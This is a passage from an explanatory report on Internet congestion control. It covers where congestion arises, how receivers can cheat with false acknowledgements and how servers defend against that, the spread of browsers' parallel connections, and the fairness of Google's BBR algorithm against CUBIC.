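*Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (Singh, Sarpkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined packets on a 100-gigabit backbone link between Los Angeles and Dallas in November 2025. Many packets arrived with no gap between them, as they would after leaving a queue, even though the link was not full. This means queues also form in the core of the network, but the gaps between packets do not show whether long flows were competing there.

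### Congestion in homes and on mobile networks

In *Dissecting Last-mile Latency Characteristics*, Bajpai, Eravuchira and Schönwälder measured delays between homes and their providers for a month. They used 696 probes in the United States and the European Union and 1,245 from a second platform, which covered British providers. The delays were stable and did not follow the daily rise and fall in traffic.

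*Persistent Last-mile Congestion* (Fontugne, Shah and Cho, 2020) surveyed 646 networks in 98 countries and found no significant daily pattern of delay in about 90% of them. The congested networks included large consumer providers, some of which had been congested for years. The number of congested networks rose from 45 in September 2019 to 70 in April 2020, during the pandemic lockdowns. The survey used the median delay across each network's probes, so it would have missed congestion that affected fewer than half of a network's probes.

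In download records from about 150,000 Tokyo addresses, median broadband speeds fell by more than half at peak hours at two of the three largest providers. Both relied on an old shared network with equipment that was expensive to upgrade. The third had its own fibre and showed no such drop. Mobile speeds held steady. Cellular networks isolate users from one another, so a phone's flows compete mainly with each other.

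In homes with fast lines, the bottleneck is now often the Wi-Fi rather than the provider's line. Sharma, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Prevalence of WiFi Bottlenecks in Home Access Networks*, tested 52 households, mostly around Chicago. Where the provider's line exceeded 800 Mbps, the Wi-Fi was slower than the line in every measurement. Where the line was below 100 Mbps, the Wi-Fi was seldom the slower of the two. All of a household's wireless devices share the Wi-Fi, and a provider that isolates its customers from one another does not separate the devices within a home. But Sharma and colleagues measured how fast each link could go, not how often ordinary traffic filled it.

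Brown and colleagues treat places with very little capacity as an open question. On a link so slow that less than one packet fits in transit, timeouts can starve an arbitrary set of flows for about 20 seconds at a time. Users in rural areas and developing countries are most likely to have such links. Brown and colleagues expect isolation to help there too, because much of the growth is in cellular and satellite networks.

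### Collapse, unfairness and cheating

If senders seldom compete, collapse may be unlikely, unfairness may be rare, or senders may have little incentive to cheat. The evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

A network whose flows rarely compete may still need congestion control. Spare capacity makes collapse less likely, but all these measurements come from a network where most senders slow down. Suppose a server with a 10-gigabit connection sends a file to a home with a 100 Mbps line. With congestion control, the server settles near 100 Mbps even if no other flow is present. Without congestion control, it could send a hundred times as much, and the provider would drop 99% of the packets after they had crossed every earlier link. Enough such servers would fill the links that now have room to spare, as in Floyd's simulation of undelivered packets.

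Unfairness can be extreme, and even if it is rare on average, it can be a daily problem for some users, such as customers of a provider with congested shared equipment. *Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2025) analyses how each algorithm ties its fair share to a signal such as the loss rate, and shows that some ways of doing this starve competing flows. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a flow designed for L4S's short queue averaged 54 Mbps when the only bottleneck was a home line with separate queues. When they added an ordinary shared queue earlier in the path, the flow averaged between 10 and 28 Mbps, depending on where the congestion was.

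This view most strongly supports the claim that senders have little incentive to cheat. In Park's game, Alice and Bob each want as much of a 10 Mbps link as they can get. If each wanted only 4 Mbps, both would get it whether or not they showed restraint, so even a completely selfish Alice would have no reason to change her software. She might gain a little if she had long downloads to make. If she met a competitor 1% of the time and an aggressive algorithm tripled her rate on those occasions, her average rate would rise by at most 2%.

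Spare capacity can therefore explain Alice's good behaviour even if she isn't cooperating. Nobody could tell from her record what she would do if she and Bob each wanted 9 Mbps.

Companies that write their own software may have more to gain than Alice does, because even rare congestion can stall a video, and a large service has many viewers. Brown and colleagues observe that companies appear to have responded to greater isolation by developing more aggressive algorithms. One would expect this if their earlier restraint had depended partly on how often flows competed.

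Rare competition also can't explain why senders began to restrain themselves, because Jacobson and Karels's code spread when the ARPANET was heavily loaded. Spare capacity may have helped preserve that restraint later, but something else, such as Berkeley Unix's defaults, must have established it.

### What could overturn or settle the view

Competition would become common again if many long transfers, each able to use all the bandwidth it could get, shared the same queues. Software updates are already transfers of this kind, and Kirci and colleagues saw unusual traffic patterns when updates to popular games such as Fortnite came out. Bulk downloads by AI agents could also compete in this way. Competition could also return if network upgrades slowed or demand rose suddenly. During the pandemic lockdowns, Internet traffic rose by more than 30%, and Netflix and YouTube temporarily reduced video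 quality in Europe to lower the load on networks.

Brown and colleagues looked for signs of competition in 9,894 M-Lab speed tests from June 2023 by searching for sudden changes in a flow's speed, which might mean that another flow had started or stopped. They excluded 5,761 tests with too little data, 4,008 in which the application or receiver had limited the flow, and 90 that probably used mobile links. That left only 35 tests, most of which had few changes in speed.

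The remainder is small partly because of the filters. Brown and colleagues excluded a flow if its application or receiver had limited it at all. They also classed a flow as mobile if its round-trip time varied by at least 100 milliseconds, although a long queue on a home line can cause the same variation. They acknowledged that such data could not settle the question, because a flow's record doesn't show what would have happened if the flow had competed more aggressively.

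Brown and colleagues proposed a more direct test using Nimbus, an algorithm introduced in *Elasticity Detection* (2018). A test flow regularly raises and lowers its rate. A long TCP flow in the same queue speeds up and slows down in response, while a video stream or a series of short transfers hardly reacts. When they tried this on an emulated 48 Mbps link, the measured response was clearly higher against long Reno and BBR flows than against video, short flows or constant-rate traffic. In its designers' tests, Nimbus classified the other traffic correctly at least 85% of the time under a range of conditions, but it works best when competing flows react within a few round trips.

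To settle the matter, researchers would need to run this test at random times, including peak hours, from homes and phones in rich and poor regions. They would also have to allow for any competition the test flow itself may create by trying to fill the link. A content company could measure the incentive to cheat more directly by using a more aggressive algorithm for a random sample of its transfers. If those transfers finished no sooner than the rest, the company would currently gain little by abandoning restraint.

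## How much cheating pays and how common it is

If cheating was profitable but rare, something other than self-interest, such as defaults or norms, must have restrained senders. If cheating gained them little, self-interest or spare capacity could explain why they rarely did it.

Most Internet users download far more than they upload, so the congestion control that limits their speed runs on someone else's server, where they can't switch it off. But the server depends on the user's computer to report which packets have arrived, and that computer can send false reports.

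### Receivers that send false acknowledgements

*TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that a receiver can make a standard TCP sender transmit arbitrarily fast. The receiver can do this by splitting its acknowledgements, repeating them, or sending them before the data arrives.

Splitting works because a traditional sender in slow start adds one packet to its window for each acknowledgement of new data, however little data the acknowledgement covers. A receiver that gets a 1,460-byte packet can send ten acknowledgements covering 146 bytes each. The sender's window then grows from 1 packet to 11 after one round trip and to 121 after two, compared with 2 and 4 for an honest receiver. In congestion avoidance, the window grows by about ten packets per round trip instead of one.

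A receiver can exploit fast recovery by sending repeated duplicate acknowledgements. After resending the missing packet, the sender treats each further duplicate as a sign that another packet has left the network, and may send a new one. The receiver can therefore keep the sender transmitting new packets, regardless of what has arrived.

A receiver can make the path look shorter than it is by acknowledging data before it arrives, which is called "optimistic" acknowledgement. If acknowledgements come back in half the true round-trip time, a TCP sender transmits about twice as fast at the same loss rate. A receiver that also acknowledges lost packets hides the congestion from the sender completely. This leaves gaps in the receiver's data, but a web client can request the missing bytes in another transfer.

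Savage and colleagues traced these weaknesses to the sender behaviour specified in the IETF's 1999 standard, not to bugs in particular products, so computers that followed the standard were vulnerable.

Cheating can make a short download much faster. An honest receiver needs seven round trips to download a 1-megabyte file if the sender starts with ten packets and the network drops none. A receiver that splits each acknowledgement into ten needs only three, because the sender transmits 10 packets, then 110, then the rest. The gain for a long download depends on where the bottleneck is. If the bottleneck is the user's own line and nobody else is using it, an honest download already fills the line, and false acknowledgements only lengthen the queue.

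Engineers fixed the splitting problem by making senders count bytes instead of acknowledgements. Allman noted in *TCP Congestion Control with Appropriate Byte Counting (ABC)* (2003) that this could also improve performance for honest receivers, though it sometimes caused larger bursts. Linux used byte counting with Reno from version 2.6.16, according to Wei's *MSS and cwnd increase* (2006). The IETF recommended byte counting in a 2009 standard, which allowed senders to limit the effect of repeated acknowledgements but did not require it. In the same standard, the IETF conceded that the Internet "to a considerable degree, relies on the correct implementation" of congestion control.

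Early acknowledgements were harder to prevent. Savage and colleagues proposed that the sender put a random number in each packet and that the receiver return a value calculated from all the numbers it had received. A receiver that had missed a packet could not produce the right value. But the scheme required new software at both ends, and vendors did not adopt it.

### Early acknowledgements as an attack

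Unlike a selfish receiver, who wants the requested data, an attacker who wants only to generate traffic can ignore gaps in what arrives. Sherwood, Bhattacharjee and Braud (2005), in *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse*, studied an attacker who requests large files from many servers and sends them all early acknowledgements.

An acknowledgement takes 40 bytes and can cover a whole window of *w* bytes. The server answers with *w*/*m* packets, each containing *m* bytes of data and a 40-byte header. Each byte the attacker sends can therefore draw out

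*w* × (1/40 + 1/*m*)

bytes from the servers. With a window of 65,535 bytes and 1,460-byte packets, that is a factor of 1,683, so a 56-kilobit modem could in principle draw out about 94 Mbps. With the largest windows TCP allows and very small packets, the factor exceeds 30 million.

The attack also worked on real machines, though less powerfully. Against a single server, it drew out 252 times the attacker's own traffic for Linux and 41 times for Windows XP. The Linux figure was about 18% of the theoretical maximum, partly because the attack program sent four acknowledgements per window to stay in step with the server. In another test, the attacker used an old 100 MHz PC on a home line with a 128 kbps upload against a server behind a 10 Mbps link. Another user's 100 MB download from that server took 780 seconds instead of 89.

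In a simulation by Sherwood and colleagues, one attacker on a 1.5 Mbps line reached 99.9% of the predicted traffic with 512 servers. They did not try the attack on many real servers at once because they considered that irresponsible and possibly illegal.

To argue that the attack could cause a wide collapse, Sherwood and colleagues compared it with the Slammer worm of 2003, which generated about 31 gigabytes per second and made many access links unusable. They calculated that five attackers on 45 Mbps lines could match Slammer's traffic with ordinary TCP settings. Criminals already controlled networks of more than 200,000 computers. But Slammer had not collapsed the core of the Internet, and Sherwood and colleagues could not estimate how many attackers it would take to do so. They showed that the attack could do great damage, but only extrapolated from this to a collapse of the whole Internet.

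They also proposed a defence that needs changes only at the server. At random moments, the server withholds one packet and sends the rest of the window. An honest receiver reports the gap, and the server sends the packet without slowing down. A cheating receiver can't tell which packet the server withheld, so it eventually acknowledges one that was never sent, and the server closes the connection. When the server withheld a packet every 100 to 200 acknowledgements, a 100 MB download by an honest receiver took 0.03 seconds longer.

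Even so, the defence did not become part of standard TCP. CERT Coordination Center's *Optimistic TCP acknowledgements can cause denial of service* (2005) describes it but notes that the IETF had not approved it. Sun confirmed that Solaris was affected, while most vendors CERT contacted gave no statement. A note in Ubuntu's *CVE-2005-3675* (2005) calls the flaw a "very general issue, and not presently addressed".

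### The same flaw twenty years later

QUIC, a newer transport protocol that runs over UDP and encrypts most of its headers, is gradually replacing TCP on the web. It gives every packet its own number, so a server can skip a number without withholding any data. A client that acknowledges the skipped number reveals that it is acknowledging packets it has not received. The QUIC standard makes this check optional.

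Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, tested 16 server implementations and found that 11 never skipped a packet number, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mozilla. They then attacked those 11 from a client with a 5 Mbps connection. Microsoft's server reached 1.5 Gbps before closing the connection after about two seconds. With permission, they also attacked a large content delivery network, which sent up to 100 Mbps towards a client limited to 1 Mbps.

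Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) reports that the company patched its servers within about five weeks of the warning and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Its servers now skip packet numbers more often when a connection sends faster. The developers of Go's *quic* library added the defence too.

### A cheat that breaks no rule

Some applications could gain by sending more than they need while staying TCP-friendly. Online games and remote logins send a packet only now and then. If one is lost, too few packets follow it to produce three duplicate acknowledgements, so the sender has to wait for its retransmission timer, usually at least a second. Mondal and Kuzmanovic (2009), in *Upgrading Mice to Elephants*, calculated the average response time for round-trip time *R*, timer *T* and loss rate *p* (below one half) as

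*R* + *T* × *p*/(1 − 2*p*)

With a 10-millisecond round trip, a one-second timer and 5% loss, the average response time is 66 milliseconds. A player can shorten it by filling the gaps with dummy packets, which keep the window open and trigger duplicate acknowledgements. If only a third of losses then lead to a timeout, the model gives about 31 milliseconds. In general, the study found that padding could make responses two to three times faster.

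Floyd and Fall's test for TCP-friendliness would not catch this, because the padded flow sends no faster than TCP allows. But if everyone did it, a game that needs a few kilobits per second would take a full share of the link. Mondal and Kuzmanovic found that padders would still do better than honest players on the resulting congested network. They also found that adding a few small packets after each burst, or sending each packet twice, works better for the player than padding and adds less traffic, so a selfish player who knew this would have no reason to flood the link.

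### Browsers and download tools

Opening parallel connections is the best-documented way to take more than one flow's share. In *Number of persistent connections per HTTP server?*, Minshall (2002) recalled that around 1996 many engineers felt that opening four connections at once was "evil". He suspected that the web standard's limit of two was chosen partly to avoid criticism, and thought that most browsers used four anyway.

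Internet Explorer, the market leader, followed the standard more closely. According to Microsoft's *Connectivity Enhancements in Windows Internet Explorer 8*, versions up to 7 opened four connections to servers using the older HTTP/1.0 but only two, the standard's recommended limit, to those using HTTP/1.1. Version 8 raised the limit to six on broadband but kept it at two for HTTP/1.1 servers on dial-up, where extra connections would have congested the user's own line.

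Opera already allowed eight parallel connections. A reader commenting on Souders (2008), *IE8 speeds things up*, predicted that other vendors would ignore the rule once the market leader did, and Souders (2008), in *Roundup on Parallel Connections*, expected Firefox 3 to move to six as well. The standard soon changed to match what browsers were doing. Nottingham (2009) proposed new wording that dropped any fixed number as "impractical for many applications" but still asked browsers to be conservative. The working group closed the issue that December, as Bormann (2012) pointed out to colleagues who had not noticed.

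A browser that opened six connections could take three quarters of a link it shared with a neighbour's browser that still opened two. Browser makers also had a reason to add connections even without a larger share, because an HTTP/1.1 connection delivers responses in order and a slow one holds up everything behind it. Extra connections let a browser fetch other parts of the page in the meantime.

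The extra connections also hurt websites. When Merrill tested an Apache web server with browsers that opened six connections, the number of users it could serve acceptably fell by 60%. This may have helped to discourage browser makers from adding ever more connections. DiffusionData's *connection limitations* lists six connections for Firefox and Chrome, though Internet Explorer went up to 13 in version 11.

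HTTP/2, published in 2015, removed much of the need for parallel connections by interleaving many responses on one. Its designers wanted faster pages, but the change also made browsers less aggressive. When a packet loss halves one connection's window, a browser's total window falls by a twelfth if it has six equal connections, but by half if it has only one. Larger initial windows made up for some of what browsers lost at the start of a transfer.

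Download tools had a plainer motive for opening several connections, since a single large file has no other responses to wait behind. Mondal and Kuzmanovic name FlashGet and BitTorrent as greedy applications that slow down other people in the same home. When the bottleneck is a household's own line, the person slowed down is often a housemate who can complain, and the provider has little reason to intervene.

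### Live audio and video

UDP does not force live media to slow down, and Floyd and Fall feared the consequences, but most video-calling software adapts its rate.

One reason video calls slow down under congestion is that the delay they cause would otherwise soon make them unusable. Suppose a caller sends 2 Mbps of video over a 1.5 Mbps uplink with a large buffer. The queue grows by half a megabit every second, and after three seconds each new packet waits a full second. Lowering the picture quality until the call needs 1.2 Mbps lets the queue drain. Google's algorithm for WebRTC, the standard for calls inside browsers, lowers the video rate when delays start to grow or losses become heavy. Streaming services mostly deliver recorded video from web servers over TCP or QUIC, so it uses the congestion control built into those protocols.

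Self-interest is a weaker restraint on small flows. Slowing down a 64-kilobit-per-second phone call on a busy gigabit link would not noticeably shorten the call's delay. One such call does almost no harm, but about 15,600 of them would fill the link.

Media protocols that adapt may still depend on honest receivers. In some, the receiver reports the loss rate and the sender uses it in the TCP-friendly formula to set its speed. A receiver that reports 0.01% loss instead of 1% gets data ten times as fast.

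### Which account fits the pattern

The number of vulnerable servers does not measure how many clients cheat. False acknowledgements are also hard to observe from outside, because QUIC encrypts acknowledgements and, as Navarre and Bonaventure found, their attacking client's upload traffic looked normal. Cloudflare found no exploitation, which is useful evidence, but it comes from one company and concerns one flaw. Operators of servers that skip packet numbers could measure cheating better by counting the connections those servers close for false acknowledgements, excluding those caused by bugs.

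On present evidence, false acknowledgements seem easy to send but rare. According to an IETF draft on detecting them, self-interest was a likelier motive than attack, because a receiver could greatly speed up its own downloads. If users pursued every such gain, the cheat should have spread. A better explanation for its rarity is that a TCP receiver's code is part of the operating system, and few people alter it. Spare capacity also helps explain it, because a user whose own line is the bottleneck gains little on a long download.

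Parallel connections were common and tolerated, although they broke a written recommendation. A few browser makers could introduce them to millions of users in one update and defend them publicly as a way to load pages faster. The largest vendor followed convention for years but abandoned it when the benefit became large enough. The makers' interest in fast pages explains both the rise to six connections and the later return to one, while an interest in taking bandwidth from competitors would explain only the rise.

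Router enforcement explains little of this difference, because a router that shares capacity by flow gives more to users who open extra connections and can't detect a false acknowledgement. It is harder to tell whether defaults or low stakes explain it, but QUIC offers a test. Its code usually ships inside the application, so a browser or download tool can change how it acknowledges packets without changing the operating system. If operating-system defaults were the main barrier, false acknowledgements should become more common as QUIC spreads. If they remain rare even where downloads compete for a shared link, defaults and low stakes would both be poor explanations, and vendors' concern for their reputation would become more plausible.

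## What large companies did when they wrote their own algorithms

Google runs YouTube's servers and also makes the Chrome browser, so it can change both ends of a connection. A company in that position doesn't need to persuade an operating-system vendor or deceive anyone else's server. If defaults were the only reason senders slowed down when the network was congested, such companies should have been the first to stop doing so.

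### Faster recovery and larger first bursts

Linux, which runs on most web servers, departed from the standard first. It made CUBIC its default in 2006, more than a decade before the IETF published a specification of it. CUBIC's designers wanted to fix Reno's slow recovery on fast, long paths. If a loss occurs at a window of *W* packets, CUBIC cuts the window to 0.7*W*, and *t* seconds later the window is

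0.4 × (*t* − *K*)³ + *W*, where *K* = ∛(0.75*W*)

The window grows quickly at first, levels off near *W*, and then speeds up again so the sender can find more capacity. It takes *K* seconds to return to *W*. On a 10-gigabit path with a 100-millisecond round trip, *W* is about 83,000 packets and *K* is about 40 seconds, compared with more than an hour for Reno.

*Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) suggests that CUBIC replaced Reno partly because it was not very friendly to Reno flows. Operators who cared about throughput had little choice but to switch. This resembles the spiral Floyd feared, except that CUBIC still slows down after every loss.

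In 2010, Google proposed raising the initial window, the amount a new connection may send before any acknowledgement returns, from about three packets to ten, so that many web responses could arrive in a single round trip. Critics included Jim Gettys, an engineer who had drawn attention to the long queues in home equipment. Browsers already opened six connections to a server, so the larger window could put 60 packets into the network at once. A 1 Mbps line needs 0.7 seconds to deliver them, long enough to disrupt a phone call in the same home. Linux adopted the larger window in 2011, two years before the IETF published it as an Experimental specification.

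QUIC then made such changes easier, because its congestion control runs in the application instead of the operating system's kernel. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that operators already run their own variants of CUBIC and BBR over QUIC, and that these can behave very differently from the kernel versions.

### How BBR sets its rate

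Reno and CUBIC speed up until a queue overflows. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, is designed to fill the path without building a queue. It tracks the highest rate at which the network has recently delivered its packets and the lowest recent round-trip time, which should be the path's delay without a queue. Their product is its estimate of the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that exactly fills the path. At 50 Mbps and 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 250,000 bytes, or about 167 packets.

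BBR can't measure both quantities at once. It can find spare bandwidth only by sending more, which may create a queue, and it can measure the path's own delay only when the queue is empty. The first version therefore alternates between them:

1. For one round trip, it sends at 1.25 times its bandwidth estimate to see whether the delivery rate rises.
2. For the next, it sends at 0.75 times the estimate to drain any queue it has built.
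3. For six more, it sends at the estimated rate, and then the cycle starts again.
4. If ten seconds pass without a lower round-trip time, it cuts its data in transit to four packets for at least 200 milliseconds and measures the delay again.

BBR also limits unacknowledged data to twice the BDP. Google added this cap as a safeguard for networks that delay or batch acknowledgements. The first version of BBR largely ignored packet loss.

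### One flow against sixteen

In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) ran one BBR flow against 16 CUBIC flows on a 10 Mbps link with a deep queue. The BBR flow took about 40% of the link's capacity. An equal share would have been 6%, and the CUBIC flows averaged less than 4% each. Other experiments had found that BBR's share stayed at roughly this level regardless of how many loss-based flows it competed with.

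The cap explains the constant share. When BBR probes for bandwidth, the queue overflows and every sender loses packets. The CUBIC flows slow down in response, but BBR does not, so its measured delivery rate rises. This repeats until BBR reaches its cap.

Suppose the queue holds *q* packets, far more than the path itself, and the CUBIC flows account for a fraction *p* of them. They then also have a fraction *p* of the link's capacity *c*, and BBR's bandwidth estimate is (1 − *p*)*c*. When BBR pauses to measure the delay, its own packets drain but the other flows' *pq* packets remain. It therefore mistakes their queueing delay, *pq*/*c*, for the delay of the path. Its cap becomes

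2 × (1 − *p*)*c* × *pq*/*c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

BBR itself has (1 − *p*)*q* packets in the queue. It stops growing when the two amounts are equal, at *p* = ½. The number of CUBIC flows doesn't appear in the calculation, so BBR gets half the link whether it competes with one CUBIC flow or sixteen. The pauses to measure delay, during which it sends almost nothing, help bring its average down to about 40%. As a check, Ware and colleagues doubled the cap to four times the BDP. The same calculation then gives a share of 75% before allowing for pauses, and the flow settled close to that.

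An early Google presentation had shown BBR yielding bandwidth to CUBIC when queues were deep. Ware and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it depended on the length of the test, because BBR can take minutes to reach its full share in a deep queue. In shallow queues, BBR's probing could nearly starve loss-based flows. *When to use and when not to use BBR* (Cao, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found that BBR was often unfair to other flows in the conditions where it performed well.

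### Measuring harm

Ware and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also proposed in 2019 that engineers judge a new algorithm by the harm it does to existing traffic. For a measure such as throughput, where more is better,

harm = (performance alone − performance in competition) / performance alone

If a CUBIC flow gets 100 Mbps alone and 50 Mbps beside another CUBIC flow, the harm is 0.5. If it gets only 20 Mbps beside a new algorithm, the harm is 0.8, and the new algorithm fails because it harms the CUBIC flow more than another CUBIC flow would. The test doesn't require equal shares, which existing algorithms often don't achieve. Engineers can also apply it to delay or loss. The IETF's 2025 guidance uses a similar comparison.

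Google revised BBR twice. Version 2, released in 2019, slows down in response to losses and congestion marks. It sometimes stopped looking for bandwidth too early, so version 3, from 2023, keeps probing until losses or marks pass a threshold or the delivery rate stops rising. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, tested all three versions against a single loss-based flow. Against CUBIC, they found:

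| | Shallow queue | Deep queue |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | more than a fair share | less |
| Version 2 | less | less |
| Version 3 | close to a fair share | less |

Version 1's 40% is less than a fair share here because there is only one competing flow.

Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, searched a much wider range of conditions. They measured relative harm, which is the loss a flow suffers beyond what equal sharing would cause, so zero means a fair outcome. With five CUBIC flows and one BBR flow on a 25 Mbps link with a shallow queue, relative harm fell from 0.68 under BBR version 1 to 0.09 under version 3. On fast paths with long round trips, it hardly improved. In one test at 200 Mbps and 160 milliseconds, a CUBIC flow sharing the link with two version 3 flows settled at about 4 Mbps, when an equal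 share would have been 67 Mbps. Its average over the whole three-minute test was about 23 Mbps, so including the time before the flows settled would have made the problem look much milder.

### The adoption game

Websites have a reason to switch to BBR if it takes bandwidth from CUBIC. Mishra and colleagues modelled the choice as a game in which each website picks CUBIC or BBR to maximize its throughput. They found that BBR's advantage shrinks as more flows adopt it.

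As a simplified example, suppose ten flows share a 100 Mbps link. The BBR flows together always take 40 Mbps, as the cap roughly implies, and the CUBIC flows divide the rest.

| BBR flows | Each BBR flow (Mbps) | Each CUBIC flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |

When only one flow uses BBR, a CUBIC flow that switches to BBR goes from 6.7 to 20 Mbps. When four flows use BBR, a CUBIC flow that switches drops from 10 to 8 Mbps, and a BBR flow that switches back to CUBIC drops from 10 to 8.6 Mbps. No flow gains by switching at that point, so four BBR flows and six CUBIC flows form a Nash equilibrium.

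In the full model, the BBR flows' combined share grows less than proportionally as their number increases. Mishra and colleagues tested every mix of BBR and CUBIC among 50 flows on links of 50 and 100 Mbps, and found equilibria within the predicted range except where queues were very deep. Deeper queues favoured CUBIC. When they mixed round-trip times of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, the flows still using CUBIC at equilibrium were those with the shortest round trips.

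In Park's game, Alice gains by dropping her restraint, whatever Bob does. In this game, switching to the more aggressive algorithm benefits a player only until enough others have switched, which would stop a race between these two algorithms. But the players can't choose a third algorithm that is more aggressive than both.

Mishra and colleagues also found that replacing some CUBIC flows with BBR hardly shortened the queue. Delay fell substantially only when all ten flows in the test used BBR. A website that switches early therefore gets extra bandwidth, partly at others' expense, but the short queues BBR was meant to produce depend on nearly everyone switching.

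### Objections to the game

Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers at Google, objected in a mailing-list discussion of the paper started by Taht (2022) that the model covers only long transfers in a steady state. On real links, short flows constantly arrive and cause losses, and CUBIC may not have time to recover between losses. On a 30-millisecond path where a flow's fair share is 25 Mbps, CUBIC can't use that share if losses come more often than about every two seconds. At 10 Gbps and 100 milliseconds, it needs about 40 seconds between losses, the value of *K* calculated above. Cardwell said that BBR was meant only to withstand such losses, not to beat CUBIC in long transfers.

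Another participant asked whether established flows should slow down when new ones arrive. Cardwell agreed that they should and said he objected only to how Reno and CUBIC do it. If he is right, some of BBR's higher throughput comes from capacity that CUBIC would have left idle, and websites would still have a reason to switch to BBR after its advantage in long transfers disappeared.

*Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance* (Srivastava, Fund and Panwar, 2023), an experimental study, also challenges the prediction of a mixture. Sarpkaya and colleagues cite it to show that small adjustments within one version of BBR can significantly change how it behaves. The two predictions are compatible, because Mishra and colleagues' reasoning leads to universal adoption if each BBR flow gets more than an equal share of bandwidth no matter how many other flows use BBR.

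Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, found that competing BBR and CUBIC flows may never settle into stable shares of bandwidth. If CUBIC has a large window when BBR pauses to measure the delay, the queue doesn't empty, and BBR's delay estimate is too high. This raises BBR's cap for the next ten seconds, and BBR takes bandwidth from CUBIC. At the next pause CUBIC's window is small, so BBR measures the true delay, its cap falls, and CUBIC recovers. In their tests with ten flows and a fairly shallow queue, BBR took more than its fair share on average, especially when few flows used it. Models that assume a steady state, including the one behind the adoption game, predicted these shares less accurately than a model that followed the flows over time. BBR versions 2 and 3 reduce the swings but have other drawbacks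 in fairness or responsiveness.

### Who uses BBR

In *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census*, Mishra, Sun and colleagues (2019) found BBR on about 18% of 20,000 popular websites, or 22% counting a variant. They estimated that BBR carried over 40% of Internet traffic, because a few large companies that use it send so much data. They expected some form of BBR to replace CUBIC.

When Mishra and colleagues repeated the census between June and October 2023, CUBIC was still the most common algorithm. BBR's share of websites had shrunk, and some sites had switched back to CUBIC. This fits the adoption game better than it fits the 2019 forecast, but the census counts websites, not traffic, and doesn't show why a site changed. Sites usually chose BBR for streaming video and often used CUBIC for static content.

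*CCAnalyzer* (Ware, Philip and colleagues, 2024), another 2023 survey, found version 1 of BBR in wide use at Cloudflare and Akamai, two large content delivery networks, while Fastly, a competitor, used CUBIC. The Akamai result conflicts with Mishra and colleagues' survey, which attributed an undocumented family of algorithms to the company and found it on 6% of sites, including those of Apple and Hulu. *VCCAnalyzer* (Kaneria, Ware and Seshan, 2025) examined streaming services including Disney+, Hulu and Twitch and found some variation in their congestion control.

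By 2025, all Google sites used version 3 of BBR, according to Ware and colleagues. The IETF had not approved it, and better coexistence with CUBIC was a condition of standardisation. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), the working group's March draft, gives its intended status as Experimental. Its editors work for Google and Meta.

### Whole services and starved flows

Tests of algorithms leave out much of what determines a service's share of bandwidth, such as how many connections it opens and how it chooses video quality. Prudentia, a Carnegie Mellon project, therefore ran live services against each other on a shared link. In results published in 2024, the losing service got on average 70% of its max-min fair share. One popular file-distribution service left a competitor with only 16% of its fair share. *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, by Philip,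 Seshan and colleagues, argues for regular audits of this kind. One of its examples is a parent whose video call drops because someone else in the house is installing an update.

A flow can also starve when no sender is aggressive. Venkat Arun, Mohammad Alizadeh and Hari Balakrishnan proved in 2022 that a broad class of algorithms designed to keep delays short can't always prevent this. These algorithms settle within a narrow range of delays, so a small difference in measured delay can correspond to a large difference in rate. Delay also varies for reasons unrelated to congestion, for example when Wi-Fi equipment holds back acknowledgements and releases them together. Suppose two senders set their rates in inverse proportion to the queueing delay they measure, and the true delay is 1 millisecond. If Wi-Fi adds 4 milliseconds to one sender's measurements, that sender transmits at a fifth of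 the other's rate, although both follow the same rule.

The proof applies when variation in delay that is unrelated to congestion is more than twice the range of delays in which the algorithm settles. Arun and colleagues also demonstrated starvation in experiments with BBR and two other algorithms, so a starved competitor does not prove that a company cheated.

### Defection or innovation

BBR addressed real faults in CUBIC, namely long queues and poor recovery from frequent losses, but on some links part of its throughput came from other people's flows. The 40% share appears to be accidental, because it came from a safeguard whose effect under competition BBR's designers had not described. Even so, Google and others deployed version 1 widely before anyone understood its effect on competing traffic. According to Mishra and colleagues, companies that adopted BBR, including Dropbox and Spotify,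 most often gave better throughput as their reason.

The later versions of BBR are better evidence of Google's attitude toward other traffic than the first release. Google may have made version 2 react to loss so that it would lose fewer of its own packets. That motive explains less well why Google released a version that took less than its fair share of bandwidth when competing with CUBIC, so concern for its reputation or for other traffic may have played a part. Version 3 then took back some of the bandwidth that version 2 had given up. Google also lost little by giving up bandwidth, because its traffic rarely had to compete.

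Google wrote its own algorithm, so defaults can't explain why it kept congestion control at all, but they help explain what other companies did. In the 2023 census, most early adopters still using BBR ran version 1, the version included in Linux, although a gentler one had been available for four years. A default can preserve an aggressive algorithm as well as a restrained one. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) notes that no single body has absolute authority over the Linux default, and that consensus depends mainly on evidence about performance.

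Criticism could influence BBR because Google had published the algorithm and outsiders could test it against CUBIC in their own laboratories. But 6% of popular sites used undocumented algorithms, which outsiders could only observe remotely.

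## Peer-to-peer file sharing, where users could change the software

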